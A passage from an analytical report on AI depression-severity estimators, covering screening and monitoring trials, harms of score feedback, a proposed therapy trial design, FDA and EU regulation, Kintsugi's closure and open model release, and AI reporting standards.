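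Six months later, average scores had fallen by 4.15 points without feedback, 4.19 points with feedback to the GP, and 4.91 points with feedback to both the GP and the patient. The differences were not statistically significant. Kreis and colleagues found no significant effect on costs or quality of life over a year, and estimated that feedback had a less than 50% chance of being cost-effective. Feedback to patients looked more worthwhile for those whose depression an interview later confirmed, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

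DISCOVER, another German trial, tested automated feedback online. The 1,178 participants, who all had PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more, received a standard message, a message tailored to their symptoms and circumstances, or no result (Sikorski, 2025, *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback*). The messages advised people to see a professional and linked to services. After six months, scores had dropped by 3.5 points with standard feedback, 3.7 with tailored feedback and 3.4 with none.

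About 95% of people in the feedback groups opened the message, but about 35% clicked on anything in it. Participants may not have learned much from the score, since 86% already thought they might be depressed. In the two feedback groups, 29% and 28% started psychotherapy or antidepressants, compared with 25% in the group without feedback. If that difference was real, and treatment lowered scores by an extra 3 points for those who started it, the group average would have improved by about 0.1 points, too little for a trial of this size to detect.

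#### Monitoring in general practice

The PROMDEP trial tested repeated measurement in newly diagnosed patients. Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues (2024), in *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9*, randomised 141 practices in England and Wales, with 529 patients. In the monitoring group, a researcher gave patients the PHQ-9 soon after diagnosis and asked their GPs to repeat it 10 to 35 days later. Patients got written feedback, and GPs had two hours of training.

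At 12 weeks, after adjustment for differences at the start, the monitored patients scored 0.46 points lower on the 63-point Beck Depression Inventory, a difference well within the range of chance. At 26 weeks the difference was 1.63 points, still not statistically significant, though the monitored patients reported better quality of life.

GPs recorded a follow-up PHQ-9 for only 40.9% of the monitored patients, though Kendrick and colleagues acknowledge that some GPs may have used the questionnaire without recording it. Patients with a recorded follow-up were more likely than unmonitored patients to get antidepressants and to see mental health services, which suggests that some GPs acted on the scores. But GPs who follow a study's instructions may also be quicker to treat depression. Patients with a recorded follow-up did not have significantly better depression scores than unmonitored patients.

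#### Monitoring in psychotherapy

The results look better in psychotherapy. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration, and deterioration* (de Jong et al., 2021) pooled 58 studies with more than 21,000 patients. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 among patients who were off track (improving less than expected). It also slightly reduced dropout.

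*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo and colleagues, 2018) reports an English trial of 2,233 patients. Therapists in the feedback group saw graphs of their patients' weekly scores and alerts for patients who were off track. Off-track patients finished treatment with PHQ-9 scores about 1 point lower if their therapist had received the alerts.

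Kendrick and colleagues suggest several reasons why monitoring works better in therapy than in general practice. Therapists get scores throughout treatment instead of once or twice, and they discuss the results with supervisors between sessions. Psychological services also offer a range of treatments, while GPs rely mostly on antidepressants.

But the difference may be smaller than it looks. The table puts the results on a common scale, calculated from the published figures where the researchers did not give standard deviations.

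| Feedback | Compared with | Extra improvement | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP: GP only | No feedback | 0.04 PHQ-9 points | 0.01 |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP: GP and patient | No feedback | 0.77 PHQ-9 points | 0.16 |
| DISCOVER: tailored message | No feedback | 0.3 PHQ-9 points | 0.06 |
| PROMDEP at 12 weeks | Usual care | 0.46 Beck points | 0.05 |
| PROMDEP at 26 weeks | Usual care | 1.63 Beck points | 0.15 |
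| Psychotherapy feedback, pooled | No feedback | Various scales | 0.15 |

Two of the "negative" results are as large as the pooled benefit in psychotherapy, which is statistically significant mainly because it combines so many patients. Feedback still isn't shown to work in general practice, since both confidence intervals include no effect and the PROMDEP difference at 26 weeks shrinks to 0.93 points when missing data are filled in statistically. Given the size of these effects, even accurate scores should be expected to help the average patient only a little, by perhaps 1 PHQ-9 point.

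Collecting data automatically does not seem to change this much. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight trials in depression and bipolar disorder. In three Danish trials in bipolar disorder, patients reported their mood on a smartphone every day, and a nurse contacted them if the data suggested they were getting worse. At least two of these trials also used data the phone recorded automatically, such as steps and location. Overall, the review found no clear benefit or harm in bipolar disorder. In depression, monitoring improved symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations after a year, but this estimate comes from only 262 people and is borderline statistically significant.

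### The disagreement over screening

National bodies interpret this kind of evidence differently. The American recommendation is to screen all adults, as Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025) notes. According to Kreis and colleagues, German and Canadian guidelines limit screening to people at high risk, and British guidelines don't recommend it at all.

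Supporters of screening everyone argue that doctors miss many patients with depression. Kreis and colleagues estimate that about half of cases in primary care go undetected. Effective treatments exist, a questionnaire costs almost nothing, and some people will not raise the subject themselves. Opponents reply that finding more cases does not necessarily help more people. Many of those who screen positive are not depressed, others have mild depression that would pass without treatment, and the time spent assessing them could go to patients already waiting for care.

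Much of the dispute is about what a trial of screening should compare. In some trials that favour screening, the screened patients also got extra help, such as a nurse who arranged and followed up their treatment. Supporters see this as a realistic screening programme. Critics object that the extra help could explain the benefit and might work just as well for patients whose depression the doctor had already noticed. Both sides can largely agree that screening without further support achieves little. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* describes the American recommendation as applying where treatment is available. Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, says of GET.FEEDBACK.GP that screening helps only if people who screen positive get effective treatment, which depends on doctors' skills and time and on access to specialists.

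GET.FEEDBACK.GP does not settle the argument. Everyone in it filled in the PHQ-9, including the group without feedback, so it tested whether to pass on the result rather than whether to screen. *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening* also reports that in an earlier trial, written feedback did reduce depression after six months in people with coronary heart disease. Those patients also received contact details for a local psychosomatic clinic. Their serious heart condition may have made them more willing to follow advice, or the result may have been partly chance.

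An estimator that makes screening cheaper does not resolve this disagreement. More screening helps patients only if the clinic can assess and treat the extra people who test positive.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in writing, sometimes with a machine-learning recommendation, and compared their choices with those of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not make the clinicians' choices significantly more accurate overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians made less accurate choices than they did without one.

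The Jacobs experiment suggests that a plausible justification can make a wrong score more convincing, though developers of estimators often present explanations as a safeguard. The ADAPTS system, for example, shows a justification for each symptom score. Showing the patient's exact words may work better because the therapist can judge them independently, but nobody seems to have tested this with depression scores.

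Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment had only a written description of the patient, whereas a therapist has met the patient and can ask her how she is. Asking protects best against scores that are too high, because an alert gives the therapist a reason to ask. A score that is too low gives no such reason, so if a severely depressed patient gets an estimate of 11, her therapist may dismiss a worry instead of following it up.

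Before a trial, researchers could cheaply test how scores affect therapists' decisions by showing therapists recorded sessions with scores that are correct, too high, too low or missing, and asking what they would do next. Comparing their answers when the score is too low with their answers when it is missing would show how much false reassurance the tool creates.

### Patients who learn their score or know they are being scored

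Patients may also trust a machine's judgement over their own. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Hollis and colleagues gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures tiny changes in sweating, describing the same kind of reading as a sign of stress to some and in more positive terms to others. The description strongly influenced how participants judged their own emotions, and some overrode their own impression because they thought the system had detected something they had missed. The participants were not patients, and skin sensors are different from depression scores. But products that show users an estimate may pose a similar risk. A person told that she sounds severely depressed may start to feel worse, and if she then fills in a questionnaire, her answers could agree with the estimate partly because she has seen it.

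The best evidence from people with symptoms of depression comes from DISCOVER. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of harm among 948 participants. Feedback did not noticeably increase wrong diagnoses, unnecessary treatment, worsening depression or distress about symptoms. But after one month, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of people who got standard feedback, 8.1% of those who got tailored feedback and 6.4% of those who got none.

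The difference between 12.3% and 6.4% is statistically significant (P = .01), but it was one of 16 such comparisons. Even if feedback had no effect, 16 independent comparisons would have about a 15% chance of producing at least one result this strong. The difference was no longer significant after six months. The finding is therefore uncertain, but the possible harm is serious enough that future trials should look for it. Judging by the tailored message, the wording may also matter as much as the score.

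Answering questions can affect people even if they never see a result. Sikorski interviewed 26 DISCOVER participants, and some in each of the three groups said the questions had made them recognise their symptoms. Some felt relieved or less alone, while others found the experience upsetting. An estimator that works in the background would spare patients the upset but also remove this chance to recognise their symptoms.

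No experiment seems to have tested whether patients speak differently in therapy when they know software is scoring them. They might hide symptoms to avoid an alarm, exaggerate them to get more help, or forget about the software after a few sessions. The accuracy studies are of little help here, since the Highmark callers, for example, had agreed only to ordinary call recording. If patients start choosing their words with the score in mind, the tool could become less accurate as soon as the clinic tells them about the tool.

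Researchers could openly test whether patients talk less about their symptoms when they know their therapist will see the software's score. Patients would agree to let the software analyse all their sessions for research. Before each session, researchers would decide at random whether the therapist will see the score, and tell the patient. They would then compare how much the same patients talk about their symptoms in the two kinds of session.

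### A trial design for therapy

The following design would test an estimator that alerts therapists when patients are not improving. It assumes that the tool has already passed a prospective accuracy study and its developer agrees not to change the software during the trial.

#### Groups and randomisation

The trial needs three groups. In the first, therapists provide usual care. In the second, patients fill in the PHQ-9 before each session and therapists see the scores and alerts. In the third, therapists see scores and alerts from the estimator, and patients fill in no weekly questionnaire. Comparing the estimator only with usual care would not show whether a clinic should buy it, because a free questionnaire might help patients just as much.

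The two groups' alerts should differ only in their source. Researchers should use earlier data to set both alert rules so that they flag about the same share of patients, for example 20%. Otherwise one group might do better simply because its therapists got more alerts. Therapists in both groups should respond in the same way, by asking the patient about the flagged problem at the next session, discussing the case in supervision and recording any change in treatment.

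The software should score recorded sessions in all three groups, even where therapists can't see the result. *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)* describes a trial in bipolar disorder that takes this approach. The trial monitors both groups identically, because knowing about the monitoring could itself affect patients, and withholds the information from psychiatrists in the control group. In a therapy trial, scoring every group would also show what happens to patients whose scores would have triggered an alert when nobody receives it.

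Randomising individual patients would be simpler, but a therapist who gets alerts about some patients may start to watch for the same signs in the others. Kendrick and colleagues randomised whole practices for a similar reason, but they recruited 302 patients in the monitoring group and only 227 in the control group, possibly because patients offered only usual care had less reason to join. A therapy trial can reduce both problems by randomising therapists within each clinic, enrolling patients before anyone knows which therapist they will get, and then assigning them to therapists at random. Therapists must not be allowed to choose their own group, which happened in the Eleos trial.

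#### Outcomes and size

The main outcome should be depression severity after six months, rated on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale by telephone interviewers who don't know the patient's group. Researchers should not use the estimator's own score, because it might improve when patients don't feel better. The PHQ-9 is also a poor choice, since patients in one group will have filled it in every week. Other outcomes should include daily functioning, quality of life, dropout and the number of sessions.

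Researchers also need to record each step between an alert and the outcome: whether the therapist opened the alert, how soon she raised it with the patient, what she changed, and whether the patient received the new treatment. Kendrick and colleagues could not collect such details in PROMDEP. If a therapy trial finds no benefit, researchers can use these records to tell whether therapists ignored the alerts or acted on them without success.

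The table shows how many patients each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given benefit over usual care. These numbers hold if each therapist treats 15 patients in the analysis, 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between therapists, starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% of patients drop out.

| Benefit over usual care, in standard deviations | Patients recruited per group | Therapists per group |
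|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 280 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 625 | 34 |
| 0.15 | 1,110 | 60 |

The last row is the realistic one, because 0.15 is the pooled benefit of questionnaire feedback in psychotherapy. A three-group trial would then need about 3,300 patients. It would measure the difference between an estimator and a questionnaire to within about 0.1 standard deviations, or roughly 0.6 points on the PHQ-9, but it would not prove that the estimator works as well as the questionnaire.

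#### Harms

Researchers should check for harm in the same way in every trial group, by asking patients directly and checking hospital records. Spontaneous reports are not enough. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Alison Darcy, the founder of the chatbot company Woebot, writes that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. With so many users, some must have gone to hospital or attempted suicide, so the company probably never heard about these events.

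They should record at least:

- suicidal thoughts that become more frequent, suicide attempts, self-harm and psychiatric admissions;
- worsening depression, with the definition fixed in advance;
- severely depressed patients whom the estimator placed in the minimal or mild band;
- new diagnoses and treatments in people who did not meet the criteria for depression in an interview at the start;
- unnecessary calls to crisis services, and patients who leave therapy or ask for the recording to stop.

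Sikorski and colleagues defined worsening as a rise of at least 4.4 PHQ-9 points, the smallest change they considered too large to be measurement error. They calculated this threshold from the scores of DISCOVER's participants, which had a standard deviation of only 4 because everyone had scored 10 or more. The Ash users' scores varied more, so the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 points for them.

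Trials need staff to check patients for suicidal thoughts. In PROMDEP, patients' answers triggered 318 risk assessments, 13 of which led to a rating of higher risk, even though the researchers had excluded people at risk of suicide at the start. At the same rate, a trial with 3,300 patients would need about 2,000 assessments. Researchers must tell the therapist when they find a patient in danger, whichever group the patient is in. These warnings will prevent some of the harm that a missed alert would cause in ordinary care, so the estimator could look safer in the trial than it is.

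#### Stopping rules

An independent committee should review the results when a third of the patients have been in the trial for three months, and again when two thirds have. It should pause the estimator group if serious harms are more common there than in either other group at P < 0.05, but stop the trial early for benefit only at P < 0.001. The threshold for benefit is stricter because a false finding of benefit could put an ineffective tool into many clinics, while a false alarm about harm would delay the trial somewhat.

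If a patient attempts suicide or enters a psychiatric hospital within two weeks of an estimate in the minimal or mild band, the committee should review the case within days and find out whether the therapist relied on the estimate. The trial team should switch off the scores at once if the software attaches them to the wrong patient, or if an update changes the estimates for a fixed set of test recordings.

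A trial of this size could detect a rise in suicidal thoughts as large as the one in DISCOVER, but it would need at least 2,300 patients per group to reliably detect a doubling of suicide attempts from 1% to 2%. The researchers would therefore need to track suicide attempts through hospital records after the trial, in every clinic that keeps using the tool.

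## What regulators ask for and what is already in use

A company can sell a depression estimator without running a trial like this. The evidence it must provide before selling one depends mainly on what it says the software is for.

### When an estimator is a medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA judges intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and how it is sold. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisers, the FDA counts software for assessing or monitoring patients as "diagnostics". A tool that only tracks the severity of known depression is therefore a device too.

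A new kind of device with low to moderate risk usually goes through a review called De Novo. If the FDA authorises the device, it also sets rules for that type of device. Later companies can then take a quicker route, known as 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the first authorised depression estimator would set the standard for later ones. Jay Gupta, who helps run the FDA division that reviews these tools, told the advisers that the rules for a device type may include clinical testing under the expected conditions of use and a plan for managing performance after release.

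An accuracy study could satisfy such rules without showing that patients do better. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman objects that many De Novo studies have no comparison group, and wants the FDA to require randomised trials. She points out that depression often comes and goes without treatment. That matters most for products that treat people, but also for an estimator whose maker says it improves care.

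### The wellness exemption

The FDA does not review low-risk products that only promote general health. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised that January, counts managing stress and tracking sleep as wellness, but not screening for a disease or monitoring it. A product also loses the exemption if its labels, advertising or screens mention a specific disease, a diagnostic threshold or clinical accuracy.

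The same model could be classed as a medical device or a wellness product, depending on what it tells the user. An app that analyses a user's voice and shows "PHQ-9 estimate: 17, moderately severe depression" is a device. If the company changes the message to "You sound more stressed than usual this week", it could argue that the app is a wellness product. The app may still suggest seeing a professional, as long as it doesn't name a condition or call the result abnormal. As a wellness product, the app could be sold without the company having to show anyone how often the model is wrong.

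The FDA states that a product covered by its wellness policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective. The agency also does not intend to enforce its incident-reporting rules for these products, so a company that learns of a harmful error does not have to tell the FDA.

Ash, a chatbot from Slingshot AI, shows how hard it is to separate wellness products from medical devices. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Thomas Hull, the company's psychologist, described Ash at the November 2025 meeting as support for stress and relationship problems. He said that it repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them, and that existing rules already deal with the main risks. But in Slingshot AI's own study, about four in five users scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. They were not a random sample of Ash users, but the result suggests that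 many people with serious symptoms use a product sold for everyday stress. If the company used its estimator to watch those users for worsening depression, it would be monitoring a condition, which the wellness policy does not cover.

### The decision-support exemption

Software that helps clinicians make decisions can also be exempt from device rules if it meets four conditions set by Congress. The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on the same day as the wellness guidance. At a public FDA briefing in March, someone asked about software that gives clinicians mental health recommendations based on a short voice recording. An official replied that it would probably fail the first two conditions, even if a peer-reviewed study had validated it (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The guidance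 similarly classes software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or recited sentences as a device.

The FDA has given no such answer for tools that work from text, so the last two columns below are an interpretation of its general explanations.

| Condition for exemption | Voice tool | Transcript tool for therapists | Chatbot that acts on its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Probably fails | Probably meets it, if it receives only text | Probably meets it |
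| Uses medical information about the patient | Probably fails | Probably meets it for reported symptoms, less clearly for subtle habits of language | Unclear |
| Gives a professional options, not one specific answer | A single score fails | A single score fails | Fails, because no professional is involved |
| Lets the professional check the reasons | Difficult | Possible, if it shows the patient's words | Fails |

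Software that fails the third condition may still avoid enforcement of device rules. Since January, the FDA has said it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single risk score, provided that giving only one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. A transcript tool such as ADAPTS, which shows a justification for each symptom score, might qualify. The Ash estimator outputs only a total score, so a therapist could not check the basis for it. Urgent alerts are also likely to be devices, because a therapist who has to act within minutes has no time to examine the evidence.

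A voice tool may therefore need years of review while a transcript tool with no better evidence goes straight to therapists. The FDA reasons that a therapist can read a patient's words and disagree with the software, whereas nobody can check by ear a judgement about tiny irregularities in loudness. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because in the experiment with antidepressant recommendations, clinicians made worse choices when wrong advice came with an easily understood explanation.

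Opinions differ on how much the January revisions changed. The FDA's commissioner said they would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the decision-support guidance is not a fundamental deregulation, since most of the earlier policy remains. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

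### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an independent certifying organisation, or notified body, must review it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, for example if a tool missed someone who was suicidal. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for devices that need this review, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It also bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice-based depression score in a workplace app might fall under that ban.

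Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law. Much stand-alone software there falls into class I, the lowest, and its makers declare themselves that it meets the requirements. The British regulator plans to move more software into higher classes. In Great Britain, the EU and the United States, a company can avoid device rules by claiming no medical purpose.

### Authorised products

As of November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none was a depression estimator, and no company appears to have announced authorisation of one since. The FDA stated that none of the devices was for mental health, which is slightly too broad because Canvas Dx, authorised in 2021 to help diagnose autism in children, uses machine learning.

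News reports of a first "approved" depression app refer to Rejoyn, which treats depression alongside medication and does not estimate its severity (Middleton, 2024, *First Smartphone App to Gain FDA Approval for Depression*). The FDA cleared it after a randomised trial with 386 participants.

Approvals outside the United States are harder to trace, because many organisations certify devices in Europe and makers of class I products certify their own. The nearest British example is Limbic Access, a class IIa chatbot that some National Health Service therapy services use to take referrals. It asks patients to complete questionnaires, so it is not an estimator as this report uses the term.

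### Kintsugi's four years with the FDA

Kintsugi came closest to an American authorisation. Chang, the company's founder, told the FDA's advisers that it had four formal, hour-long meetings with the agency before submission.

| Year | Subjects of the meeting |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether De Novo was the right route, and what to use as the reference standard |
| 2023 | The intended use, the reference standard again, pilot results and the design of the pivotal study |
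| 2024 | The lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, the statistical plan, and how to settle disputed diagnoses |
| 2025 | Clinical usefulness, and the design of studies on precision and human factors |

An estimator for therapy would need precision studies, which test whether a tool gives the same result when it measures the same person again, and human-factors studies, which test whether clinicians understand and use the result correctly. Kintsugi was still discussing the design of both in its last meeting.

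AI Directory's *Kintsugi shuts down opens depression detection voice AI public domain* (2026) dates Kintsugi's closure to 11 February 2026. The better evidence indicates that the FDA never had a complete application for the tool, although some accounts of the closure say the agency rejected it. Signed meeting minutes call the company's submission "upcoming", though Chang's slides from the same meeting mention a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which sounds as if the company had already filed. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports after interviewing Chang that the money ran out while the company was waiting for its final submission. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, states in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never filed, but gives no source. Chang's closing letter mentions no FDA decision.

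The company had spent about $30 million in all. Innolitics says $16 million of that went to regulatory work, again without citing a source. Hart reports that government shutdowns slowed the process and that Chang felt much of the time was spent teaching the regulator about AI. Investors' offers got worse as the money ran low, and one investor offered about $50,000 a week for $1 million in equity.

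Innolitics blames the cost of review for Kintsugi's closure and notes that the company could have avoided review by calling its product a wellness tool, as many others do. This criticism is partly fair, since a company that tried to prove its tool worked is gone while less tested products remain on sale. But clinics also need the evidence that was missing. Nobody outside the company has seen how the device performed against diagnostic interviews, and the released model did no better than chance against the PHQ-8 in pregnant women.

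Some of Kintsugi's statements to the FDA also went beyond its published evidence. Kintsugi's slides described the tool as "language-agnostic", but the pivotal study recruited only English speakers. According to the FDA minutes, when a committee member asked how such tools separate conditions with similar symptoms, Chang replied that the voice captures physiological differences between them. In the released model, the depression and anxiety scores are almost identical. The device in the pivotal study may have separated the two conditions better, but nobody can tell without the study's results.

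#### The open release

After the closure, anyone could download Kintsugi's model. This helps researchers, who would have found the pregnancy study difficult without it. Hart raises the concern that employers or insurers could use it to screen people for signs of depression without the safeguards of a clinic. Chang answers that the organisations with the most reason to misuse the model face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. Large insurers do have lawyers and regulators to worry about, but a small recruitment firm could run the model on recorded job interviews without anyone noticing.

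Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records regulators expect, such as accounts of how the developers trained the model and tested its safety. A company seeking FDA authorisation would probably have to treat Kintsugi's model as a starting point and redo much of the validation.

### The argument from low screening rates

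Chang calculated that the tool would increase mental health screening about fifteenfold, even with 35% of results indeterminate, because fewer than 4% of primary care visits now include such screening.

The table assumes that 1,000 patients each visit a practice once and that 86 of them have major depression. It also assumes that Kintsugi's tool has 75% sensitivity and specificity against an interview, the hypothetical figure on Chang's slides, and that the PHQ-9 has 85% for both, as in the pooled studies.

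| Approach | Patients with a result | Depressed patients flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 at 4% of visits | 40 | 3 | 5 |
| Voice tool at every visit, 35% indeterminate | 650 | 42 | 149 |
| PHQ-9 at every visit | 1,000 | 73 | 137 |

Chang is right that the tool would flag far more depressed patients than current practice does, but nearly all of the increase comes from testing everyone. A questionnaire given at every visit would find more cases than the tool, with fewer false alarms. If only about 57% of patients completed it, it would still match the tool's 42 cases, with about 79 false alarms instead of 149.

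The best argument for software that runs in the background is that it needs no effort from anyone, whereas practices have had a free questionnaire since 2001 and mostly don't use it. If a practice really cannot screen at more than 4% of visits, a mediocre tool that covers everyone finds more cases. But the 4% figure exaggerates the problem because it counts visits, and a patient who comes in six times a year doesn't need screening each time.

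The larger problem with Chang's argument is that it considers only the number of people screened. In the German trial GET.FEEDBACK.GP, telling GPs about positive questionnaire results did not noticeably improve their patients' depression. The practice in the example would have to assess 191 flagged patients and find treatment for 42 of them. If it already has a long waiting list, fifteen times as much screening could mostly make the list longer. The argument would be much stronger for a tool sold together with the staff to follow up its results.

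### The FDA's advisory committee

The committee met on 6 November 2025 to advise the FDA on devices that use generative AI for mental health. Its advice doesn't bind the agency. The FDA asked about AI therapists rather than severity estimators, but much of the advice applies to both, because an AI therapist has to judge how unwell its user is.

The FDA first described a hypothetical language-model app that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to the FDA minutes, members thought the app could widen access and help identify patients who needed more care. They wanted trials to compare it with something better than a waiting list, and to measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. They also asked for the rate of missed safety events, and suggested testing the app under clinicians' supervision before reducing that supervision.

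Patients' doctors would also need information. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* quotes the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman as saying that he would feel responsible for a patient he had prescribed an app to and would want regular feedback on how the patient was doing. A severity estimate could provide that feedback, but it could wrongly reassure him if it were inaccurate.

The FDA then asked about selling the app without a prescription and letting it diagnose depression by itself. Members considered this far riskier. A diagnosis requires ruling out physical illness and other psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts. Members agreed that current AI could not do this reliably. They would want close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials and a way for the app to stop or call for help when it was unsure. They saw still more risk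 in an app that diagnosed several conditions, and were very uncomfortable with unsupervised use by children and adolescents.

Speakers disagreed about the existing exemptions. Zuckerman argued that wellness and medical use overlap, since a user with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. Nicholas Jacobson, who led development of the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned against rigid rules that cover one diagnosis at a time, because patients often have several conditions and the models change quickly.

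Two months later, the FDA issued the revised guidances on wellness and decision support. Gonzalez and Newberger note that neither specifically mentions AI. The agency has also cleared one product in which patients talk to a language model, but it is for diabetes. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes how UpDoc's app discusses insulin with patients while a separate, fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan from their own doctor. A depression product could be designed similarly, with a chatbot that holds the conversation and a fixed rule for when to alert a clinician. But that rule would depend on an uncertain estimate of severity, while the insulin algorithm follows an established calculation.

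### Tools already in use and their evidence

No register covers all the estimators in use, because wellness products and exempt decision-support software need no authorisation. These are the products that their makers have published most about.

| Product | What it does | Published evidence | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (Slingshot AI) | Chatbot sold for wellness; the company has built an estimator from its conversations | Accuracy against the PHQ-9 in 422 test users | Not measured for the estimator |
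| Ellipsis Health | Estimates severity from phone calls | Accuracy against the PHQ-8 in 671 calls | Not measured |
| Kintsugi's voice tool and its released model | Estimate depression from a short recording | Accuracy against the PHQ-9 in volunteers | Not measured |
| Eleos Health platform | Transcribes therapy sessions and graphs questionnaire scores | Trial with 47 patients | Inconclusive |

The Highmark study of the Ellipsis model used stored calls, so it does not show how case managers use the scores.

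Companies also offer customer stories. Chang's slides cite Dreavita, a behavioural health platform that used Kintsugi's tool and reported a nineteenfold return on its investment. Clinicians there called the tool a "sixth sense" for patients who were starting to struggle. The slides include no patient count, comparison group or measure of depression. Clinicians who remember when the tool seemed to detect a problem will not remember the patients it missed, because nothing drew attention to them.

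Estimators may reach most therapists through software they already have. Companies such as Eleos record and transcribe sessions to write notes. Wright told the FDA's committee that such tools may evolve towards diagnosis. A supplier could add a depression score in a routine update. A clinic that had approved the software for note-taking would then be using an estimator it had never assessed, and patients who had agreed to be recorded for the notes might not know about the score.

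Authorisation does not guarantee that a product will last either. Innolitics lists several companies that failed after the FDA authorised their treatment apps. One of them, Pear Therapeutics, had three authorised products and went bankrupt in 2023 after reporting $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses. Insurers wanted evidence that the apps worked and saved money in everyday care, but the companies had already spent their money on getting authorised.

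### Reporting and appraisal standards

A clinic can use five published standards to judge a maker's evidence. Four are checklists of what researchers should report, and the fifth, PROBAST+AI, is a set of questions for judging how far to trust a study.

| Standard | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test a prediction model | 27 items, including where the data came from, how the researchers chose the sample size and handled missing data, calibration as well as ranking, and performance in different groups |
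| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Appraisal of those studies | 16 questions on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they tested it, covering participants, inputs, outcome and analysis |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy studies | 40 items, including how researchers recruited people and divided the data, whether they set the threshold in advance, who knew which results, and what happened to indeterminate results |
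| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | 17 items on AI and 10 general ones, including users' training, how often they followed the output, changes to the software during the study, errors and harms |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | 14 items added to the usual list, including the software version, how staff handled poor-quality inputs, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of errors |

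The standards follow the order of evidence fairly closely. TRIPOD+AI covers tests on stored data and on new populations, STARD-AI covers prospective accuracy studies, and CONSORT-AI covers impact trials. DECIDE-AI covers the stage between accuracy studies and impact trials. Before a large trial, a developer might let ten therapists use an estimator for three months to see whether they open the scores, understand them and know what to do next. No published study of a depression estimator appears to have done this.

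The studies described earlier have some clear omissions when judged against the checklists. STARD-AI would require Mazur and colleagues to state which data they used to set Kintsugi's thresholds. TRIPOD+AI would require Tieleman and colleagues to report the Ash model's accuracy by sex, age and race, or explain why they could not. A reader using PROBAST+AI would probably have concerns about the participants in the Ash study, because the test left out users who skip the questionnaire.

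A completed checklist shows that a study is well described, not that it is well designed. If researchers tested a model on 17 depressed people, the result will be imprecise however fully they report it. The standards also set no minimum accuracy. Whether a sensitivity of 71% is good enough depends on what the clinic will do with the score.

### Monitoring after release

Gioia Guerrieri, a psychiatrist at the FDA, told the committee that developers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, and that these tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. An estimator can gradually become less accurate even if nobody changes the model, a problem known as drift. For example, a clinic may start to see younger patients, move its sessions to video calls, or change its transcription software. Patients may also learn which remarks trigger an alert.

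#### Model updates

Developers also change the model itself. Hart argues that FDA review suits AI badly because it can force a company to freeze software that it would otherwise keep improving. Since 2022, the FDA has partly addressed this by letting companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their applications. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

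This suits an estimator that its maker retrains yearly on new recordings, but it suits one built on another company's language model less well, because the supplier may replace that model at any time and the estimator's maker can't describe the change in advance. A clinic should therefore ask for the exact version of every model in the product, and for notice before any of them changes.

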